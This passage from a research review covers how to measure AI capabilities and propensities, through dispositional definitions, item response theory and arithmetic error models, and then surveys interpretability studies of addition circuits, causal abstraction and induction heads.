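A harder case for the definition is a model whose refusal training worked so perfectly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. The definition implies that this model still has the ability as long as it would produce hate speech if it tried, even though the training seems to have removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value. If it is true, they say, they could also require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model, which they measure by how probable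 the model makes the outputs that would count as that action. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability. But this amendment makes a capability depend partly on what the model is likely to do, which weakens the distinction between capability and propensity that the word "tried" was meant to preserve.

### A curve instead of a score

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a single score cannot measure a disposition, because a disposition is a pattern in how behaviour changes with circumstances. They write the pattern as

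p(v | π, θ),

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are demands, which make a task harder, such as the number of steps in a calculation. For a propensity, they are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to act, such as a user's claim that a request is urgent or a hint that nobody is monitoring the conversation.

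They propose four steps for measuring either one:

1. Define the system.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
3. Decide how to measure those features, without using the system's own results.
4. Vary the features systematically and estimate the probability of the behaviour at each value.

The third step prevents circular reasoning, where a task counts as hard just because models fail it. The choice of v also needs care. Voudouris and colleagues introduce one of their examples as a propensity for honesty under pressure, but the behaviour they specify is giving disallowed advice, which a perfectly honest system might do.

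Their example of a capability is arithmetic, whose demands include the number of digits and the difficulty of the carrying. Bie and colleagues collected data of this kind by giving each of several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Many of the errors occurred in columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10, which Bie and colleagues call close carries. In these columns, a model carried a 1 when it should not have or failed to carry when it should have. The errors largely fit a simple rule in which a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, so its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

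With random digits, about one column in five is a close carry. The table compares two invented models: model A, which follows the rule with p = 5% and makes no other errors, and model B, which does not follow the rule.

| Digits | Close carries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 81% | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 60% | 77% |
| 100 | 20 | 36% | 0% |

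On a test with equal numbers of 5-, 10- and 20-digit sums, model A scores 89%. On a test with 20-, 50- and 100-digit sums, it scores 59%. Model B also scores 59% on the second test, but it gets every 20-digit sum right and every 100-digit sum wrong. The two models have the same average on that test, even though A is the better choice for 100-digit sums and B is the better choice for 20-digit sums.

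Real averages depend just as much on the choice of sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a score of 100% on simple additions for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored well below 100% on long additions, and that it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with any remainder at the end, and this seems to make the model misalign the digits. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the tokenizer and not just from length, and Harding and Sharadin place the tokenizer outside the model.

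### Measuring without the mechanism

Voudouris and colleagues require every disposition to have a causal basis, so a statistical regularity does not qualify as one on its own. But they claim that measuring a disposition is "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

These claims are compatible because the properties of the system can remain unknown if they stay constant. People could find out how hard a blow a glass withstands before they knew anything about molecules, as long as they used similar glasses and varied the blow. Voudouris and colleagues call their second step "Hypothesise the Causal Basis", but it concerns only the situation.

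AI models are well suited to this kind of experiment because their weights normally stay fixed during a test and testers can run them thousands of times on sums of any length. If a model succeeds less often as the numbers get longer and nothing else changes, the extra length caused the drop, regardless of which circuit does the adding.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, took this approach a long way. They used about 200,000 prompts to test three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists, and in most cases could fit the results with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers. One, r, reflects how noisy the model's computation is, and the other, q, reflects how many ways it has of going wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

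accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0004, accuracy is 99.8% at length 20, 63% at length 50 and 22% at length 100. Nobody needs to find a circuit to use this formula. Nor does a good fit reveal the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli derived the formula from the idea that small errors in attention build up over a long input, and chose a version in which those errors are correlated. A version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well.

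The independence claim is less convincing when testers want to know which capability they have measured. They can use new sums to detect a model that has only memorised the old ones, but in more complex tasks they have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can write questions that defeat it. McCoy and colleagues could detect BERT's shortcut because they thought of the rule about shared words. Examining a model's internals might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of.

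### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

The fourth step is impossible for some capabilities, because testers cannot ask a model to design a working virus to see whether it succeeds. For these cases, Voudouris and colleagues propose varying the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolating to the dangerous ones. They compare this to estimating a material's strength from its behaviour under safe loads.

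Comparing a dangerous capability to tensile strength makes the capability look easier to measure than it is. Engineers commonly measure tensile strength by pulling a sample of the material until it breaks, so they don't have to break the bridge. Testers can make as many copies of a model as they like, but this doesn't help, because they must avoid having any copy carry out the dangerous task.

Even extrapolating from easy tasks to harder ones of the same kind is risky. Someone who tested model B only up to 20 digits would not know that it fails at 100. Something similar may happen in real models. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model switches between methods as the numbers get longer. When they made the model use a single method, the formula worked again. The weights had not changed, but the model may have been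 using a different part of what they encode.

Predicting performance on a different subject adds another difficulty. Suppose a model can complete 80% of ten-step protocols for harmless bacteria. To predict that it will complete 80% of ten-step protocols for a dangerous virus, testers have to assume that the number of steps determines how hard both kinds of protocol are. The prediction may be much too high if the developers removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, or too low if the harmless protocols were unusually obscure. Voudouris and colleagues say "the primary scientific challenge" is finding demands that the two kinds of task share.

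Evidence that the same circuits handle both harmless and dangerous protocols would support extrapolating from performance on the harmless ones to performance on the dangerous ones. Evidence that the dangerous protocols need something the harmless ones never use would undermine that extrapolation. Testers do not need to know the mechanism to measure a capability on tasks they can run, but they have much more reason to want to know it when they predict performance on tasks they cannot run.

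### Item response theory and other rivals

Psychologists have long had to compare people who answer questions of unequal difficulty. Their main tool is item response theory, which many AI researchers now use. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Researchers usually estimate ability and difficulty together from a record of which systems answered which questions correctly.

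Voudouris and colleagues object that a high b shows only that many systems failed the question, not why. Two questions can have the same difficulty but require different skills, and researchers cannot tell from b how to write a third. The estimates can also shift when researchers add or remove other systems, although one model's capability cannot depend on which others took the test. These objections apply to estimating difficulty purely from results. Voudouris and colleagues accept that psychologists sometimes derive difficulty from a theory of the task. For addition, a researcher could set b by the number of close carries.

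Jo and Wilson (2026) make a more general complaint in *Position*, arguing that every score assumes some theory of capability. A plain average, for example, assumes that all questions are equally informative and that all errors are random noise around a true score. Jo and Wilson point out that AI models' errors often vary systematically with wording, settings and context.

To show that the choice of theory matters, they used four methods to analyse the results of seven open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on the task with the easier questions. Two other methods, which divide capability into separate skills, gave different scores for social reasoning. One could attribute failures at recommending films only to poor social reasoning, so its scores for that skill were lower. The other could also attribute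 them to a lack of world knowledge.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which theory they use, which sources of variation they hold fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under other theories. They do not recommend one theory for every purpose. They also consider the view that benchmarks are just engineering tools, and that it does not matter exactly what a score means if it helps developers make progress. That view may be good enough for choosing between two versions of a model, but not for claiming that a model cannot help someone make a weapon.

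Item response theory normally assumes that more ability is always better, which is not true of propensities. A system can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and make success likely when the system's propensity θ lies between them:

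P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a controls how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the highest probability to 1. In one of their examples, a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Without an upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

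This partly extends the Voudouris framework, and José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers. But Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities from propensities by whether demands or incentives affect them, whereas Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separate them by whether a higher level can do harm.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) to make models more or less inclined to take risks, seek company or answer questions beyond their knowledge. The measured propensities usually changed in the direction the prompt specified. If prompts are background conditions, as Harding and Sharadin hold, the core function has a separate level of risk aversion for each prompt.

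In a separate experiment with 12 models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to predict which questions each model would get right. Rating the questions for the propensities involved, as well as the capabilities, improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks by an average of 1.9 percentage points of AUROC, where chance is 50%. It did not reliably improve predictions on benchmarks that had contributed to the predictor's training data. The gain is small, but it fits Grey and Segerie's point that results often reflect propensity as well as capability. A model that holds back when unsure will fail some questions it could have answered, and a tester who varies only the difficulty will mistake those failures for a lack of capability.

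## Addition: a capability whose circuits have been worked out

Addition is useful for studying how a model's circuits and weights produce a capability, though it is not a dangerous capability itself. Every sum has one right answer, and researchers can write down several methods for finding it and check which ones a network uses.

### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually added nearly all the others correctly.

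The method it learned resembles reading a clock. A clock adds modulo 12: each hour is 30° around the dial, and five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network has no hand to turn, but it stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of their sum, 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives the sine, (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, the position of 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and 90°, so 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on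 the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and the right answer would beat them by just 1 to 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once. On circle k, adding 1 moves a number k times 3.2° around, and the five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The total score for an answer c is

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

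where αₖ is the weight of circle k. An answer that is wrong by 50 scores 0.998 on circle 52, almost as much as the right answer, but does badly on some of the other circles. If all five weights are 1, the right answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 50 scores 0.1, and an answer wrong by 1 scores −2.0.

Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple function of the sines and cosines from a single circle. They then changed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer.

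| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything but the five circles from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each circle | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The first four losses are practically zero, and the last is worse than guessing. The network therefore needs the ten directions and almost nothing else. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores also raised the loss, while removing other frequencies did not.

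The same network shows how a failed test can mislead. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the sums it had seen. The circles took shape between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. After that, a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, and the network's accuracy on unseen sums jumped. A tester at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network could not add, although the circuit for adding had largely formed. Someone who accepts intrinsic masks could say that the memorised answers were masking the capability.

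Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming because they measured how well the network did when they kept only the five circles. But they learned which circles to keep by analysing the finished network. They acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Clock and Pizza networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, whose attention they fixed to weight every position equally, learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

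The Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 8 and 7, 9 and 6, and 10 and 5 all add up to 3, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

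If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give answer c these scores on one circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Because of this factor, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as these sums on a 12-hour dial show.

| Sum | Right answer's score, Clock | Right answer's score, Pizza |
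|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the method cannot distinguish the two sums. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

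The researchers could tell which method each network used from its output scores. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the vectors for the two numbers. The responses to the two vectors had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

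Both networks got every sum right, so this is an observed case of multiple realisation. Someone who knew only about the Clock might look for multiplication in the Pizza network, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the network could not add. The two networks could still give different answers if someone added noise to both. The Pizza network should then fail first on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on its circles, where its scores are lowest.

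Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with varying amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict criterion. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Even for modular addition, the circuit found in one network is weak evidence about the circuit in another.

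*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. One group in a Pizza network, for example, favoured answers about four apart. Only the right answer is in every group's set.

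Whether the two networks add in the same way therefore depends on how abstractly one describes their methods. The abstract description may be enough to explain why both can add. It would be of little use to someone trying to stop the networks from adding, because a Pizza network has no equivalent of the multiplication in a Clock network's attention to disable.

### Addition in language models

Networks that only add are much simpler than language models, which learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. Two studies of how language models add reached conflicting conclusions, although both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models with between six and seven billion weights. Multiple realisation cannot explain the conflict, because the studies examined the same models.

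Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied two sizes of Llama 3, mainly the smaller one, Llama3-8B. Using activation patching on problems such as 226 − 68, they found a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers produce the answer.

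About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to perform their block's role in the calculation. Each responds to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even. On 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", neither a general algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums. They matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern they had defined.

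They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The models still got most of these problems right because other heuristics also supported the answer. Disabling neurons chosen for the particular problem did much more damage, and in Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero. To remove arithmetic from such a model, someone would have to find many separate rules, and removing one might barely lower the score.

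Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that matched too few of its heuristic neurons, but the problems it failed matched slightly more of them on average. On those problems, the neurons gave the right answer less support in total. Someone who only counted the matching neurons would have predicted the wrong failures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, think the same models use a version of the Clock. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. In each model, the vector for a number lies close to a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number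 is even.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running the model on one sum and patching in a number from another, using the fitted helix in place of the real vector. The helix had about 86% of the real vector's effect on the score of the right answer, compared with 73% for a general-purpose fit with the same number of components and 37% for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the general-purpose fit when the task was dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving x − a = 0, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

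The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active for even numbers could get that information from the circle that repeats every 2, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features are involved, but only as part of a more complex mechanism. The accounts differ on how the model combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks apply trigonometric identities, as the small networks do, but they could not isolate that step, and it may not exist if the bag-of-heuristics account is right. They also say that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, and that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

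The evidence does not settle whether GPT-J adds with a collection of imperfect rules or with the Clock algorithm, and it won't until someone isolates the step that combines the numbers. GPT-J gets one sum in five wrong, which fits imperfect rules more easily than an exact algorithm, though a noisy Clock would also make mistakes. Both studies used only numbers that the model reads as a single token, so neither explains how a model adds 50-digit numbers, where Bie and colleagues found the carrying errors. A model that reads one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2, also needs extra steps to put the digits together.

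In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. According to a reader's review of the paper, the model adds with learned heuristics and with features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It would help equally with 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, but it gives only the last digit, so something else in the model has to supply the tens. Anthropic says its tracing method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

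This looks closer to the bag of heuristics than to the Clock, but it also shows that heuristics and algorithms are not sharply distinct. There are only 100 possible pairs of last digits, so a model with a reliable entry for each pair would get the last digit of every sum right, however long the numbers were, provided it could find their last digits. Children who learn to add on paper also memorise the sums of single digits. For predicting what a model can do, whether its parts cover every case matters more than whether they are memorised.

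### Separate circuits for arithmetic and language

If arithmetic had its own circuit in a language model, developers might be able to disable it without harming the model's language abilities. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for such a separation in five open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. They extracted a circuit for each of ten tasks, including calculation, word problems, choosing between "is" and "are", and writing "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating the result.

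The researchers compared the circuits in two ways. First, they divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or about 11%. Second, they ran the model on one task while keeping normal activity only in the circuit for another task, and measured how much of its performance remained.

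The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar. Calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression used different circuits. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits depend mainly on the ability a task requires. They also conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, even when the language task involves parsing a sentence structured like the arithmetic expressions.

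The similarity between the circuits for numerals and number words would support predicting results in one format from results in the other. The separation from language circuits is of limited use for removing arithmetic, because a whole MLP block counts as one component in these circuits, and two circuits can use different connections but still pass through the same block. Nikankin and colleagues found that single neurons matter for arithmetic, so a developer would need to know whether language tasks also use those neurons.

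### Several explanations for one network

In all these studies, researchers support the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm by showing that the network behaves as the algorithm predicts, often after they have changed something inside the network. More than one algorithm may correctly predict the same network's behavior in these tests.

An invented example is a network that computes XOR, a logic task whose answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first neuron adds the inputs. The second subtracts 1 from their sum and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus twice the second's.

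| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit all four rows. In one, the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output is 1 when the first condition holds but the second doesn't. In the other, the first neuron already holds the answer, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no, and the output repeats it.

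An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. If a researcher runs the network on 0, 1 but copies in the second neuron's value from 1, 1, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which is closer to 0 than to 1. This favours the first interpretation, which predicts 0, over the second, which predicts 1. Researchers call the share of such swaps whose results an algorithm predicts correctly its interchange-intervention accuracy.

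Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several explanations may remain possible even with perfect accuracy on swaps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Several parts of the network reproduced XOR without error on their own, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. When they tested two algorithms using swaps, the network matched both perfectly, each in more than one place.

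XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers can rule out few explanations of how a network computes it. They can rule out more when a task has thousands of inputs, and Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock from the Pizza by their scores on many sums. But larger networks have far more parts and possible interpretations, and nobody can check them all.

Causal abstraction, the theory behind these swaps, has a more general problem. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different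 activations.

The reason is roughly this. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then work out from the input whatever value the algorithm would have at that point, and translate any change to that value back into suitable activations. The network can therefore appear to run the algorithm when the map is doing the computation, as can happen with a very flexible probe.

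Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". An untrained model cannot do this, yet the right maps achieved 100% accuracy on swaps. They also obtained near-perfect matches with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task either. Such a match therefore does not prove that a model has the capability.

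A researcher who allows any map will find mechanisms that do not exist. Most researchers avoid this problem by restricting the maps to linear ones, which can only rotate, stretch and combine the activations. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and may miss a real mechanism when they do not. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix study among the evidence that networks sometimes store information in other ways. They know of no principled way to choose a limit between linear maps and unrestricted ones. They did find that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that researchers should at least run the same search on an untrained copy of a model before trusting a match.

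Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or change what a network does. Philosophers of science commonly accept several explanations of one thing when they serve different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for conflicting explanations that serve the same purpose. They also discuss stricter criteria, and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, for people who want a single explanation.

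The pragmatic view works well for some uses. Nanda and colleagues wrecked their network's ability to add by removing ten directions, and that result would hold even if someone described those directions with a different algorithm. A developer who wants to disable a capability also needs to know whether all the circuits that can produce it share a part. If they don't, another circuit may take over when one is disabled, as backup heads do.

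Prediction has a similar limit. Two explanations that make the same predictions for every prompt a researcher has tried may make different predictions for the next one, just as the two interpretations of the invented XOR network made the same predictions for all four inputs but different ones for the swap.

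## In-context learning: a proposed circuit that was later revised

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late". Researchers call this in-context learning, and evaluators rely on it whenever they add worked examples to a prompt to get better answers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one kind of circuit might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later studies confirmed part of the claim but found that whether the claim holds depends heavily on how one measures in-context learning.

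### How an induction head works

If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, if each word in "red fox grey owl red" is one token, the head makes "fox" a more likely prediction. An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer.

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "fox" now carries the information that "red" came just before.
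2. At the second "red", the induction head looks for earlier positions that carry the information "red came just before", and finds "fox".
3. The induction head copies "fox" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The circuit needs two heads in sequence, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form it. It applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, so it works on "red fox" even if that pair never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score.

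Copying can also make a model's predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting that first "Potter" when induction heads formed during training.

### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues did not define in-context learning by performance on tasks. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, their score is

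score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500.

In models with at least two layers, the score was below 0.15 early in training and jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 is about 1.5. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their scores did not jump.

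This coincidence was one of six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models, for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of how well each line supports that claim.

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form when the score jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
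| An architecture that makes the heads easier to form also shifts the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Disabling the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No ablations |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The heads' mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
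| Small and large models develop in similar ways | – | – | Analogy |

For the architectural test, the researchers let each head match on a blend of a token and the one before it, so one layer was enough for induction. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, disabling heads indicated that induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning score.

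For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly timing and examples. One of its induction heads could sort invented entries such as "July lion" and "blue cherry" into four categories, placing about 65% of its attention on earlier entries of the right category. This example doesn't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads. Olsson and colleagues also had at most 15 snapshots of each large model, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point, so that induction heads and other mechanisms appear together.

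After the jump, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. The large model predicted every part of a text better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The score is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, so an advantage present at both tokens cancels out.

### Function vectors

Copying cannot explain the antonym example, because "late" appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with another mechanism, which Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had discovered independently. In this mechanism, certain attention heads produce a "function vector" that represents the task, such as "give the antonym". Adding this vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples.

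To find these heads, researchers run a model on many antonym prompts and average each head's output. They then shuffle the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: late, early: cold, wet:", so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. On these shuffled prompts, they replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If the probability of "dry" goes from 10% to 25%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The head's final score is its average over many prompts and tasks.

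Yin and Steinhardt formed each task's function vector by summing the average outputs of the top 2% of heads. When they inserted it a third of the way through the network, most models, though not Pythia-2.8B, recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to the shuffling.

### Disabling both kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

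This correlation makes earlier ablation results harder to interpret. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reported that disabling a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. Some of the heads responsible for this drop may also have been function-vector heads.

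Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and spared the top 2% of induction heads when they disabled function-vector heads. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They also measured the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

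| Heads disabled | Accuracy with ten examples | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same drop as for random heads | The larger drop in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | A large drop, further from that for induction heads as models get bigger | The smaller drop, though closer to that for induction heads as models get bigger |

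In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for task accuracy. Much of the earlier mechanistic work had used small models, so size explains part of the disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of it to the choice of measure.

The task comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because researchers select them for improving answers to prompts with examples, but select induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, but the tasks were of the same general kind. Sparing only the top 2% of induction heads also leaves many function-vector heads that do some induction. Neither point explains why the ranking reverses on the other measure.

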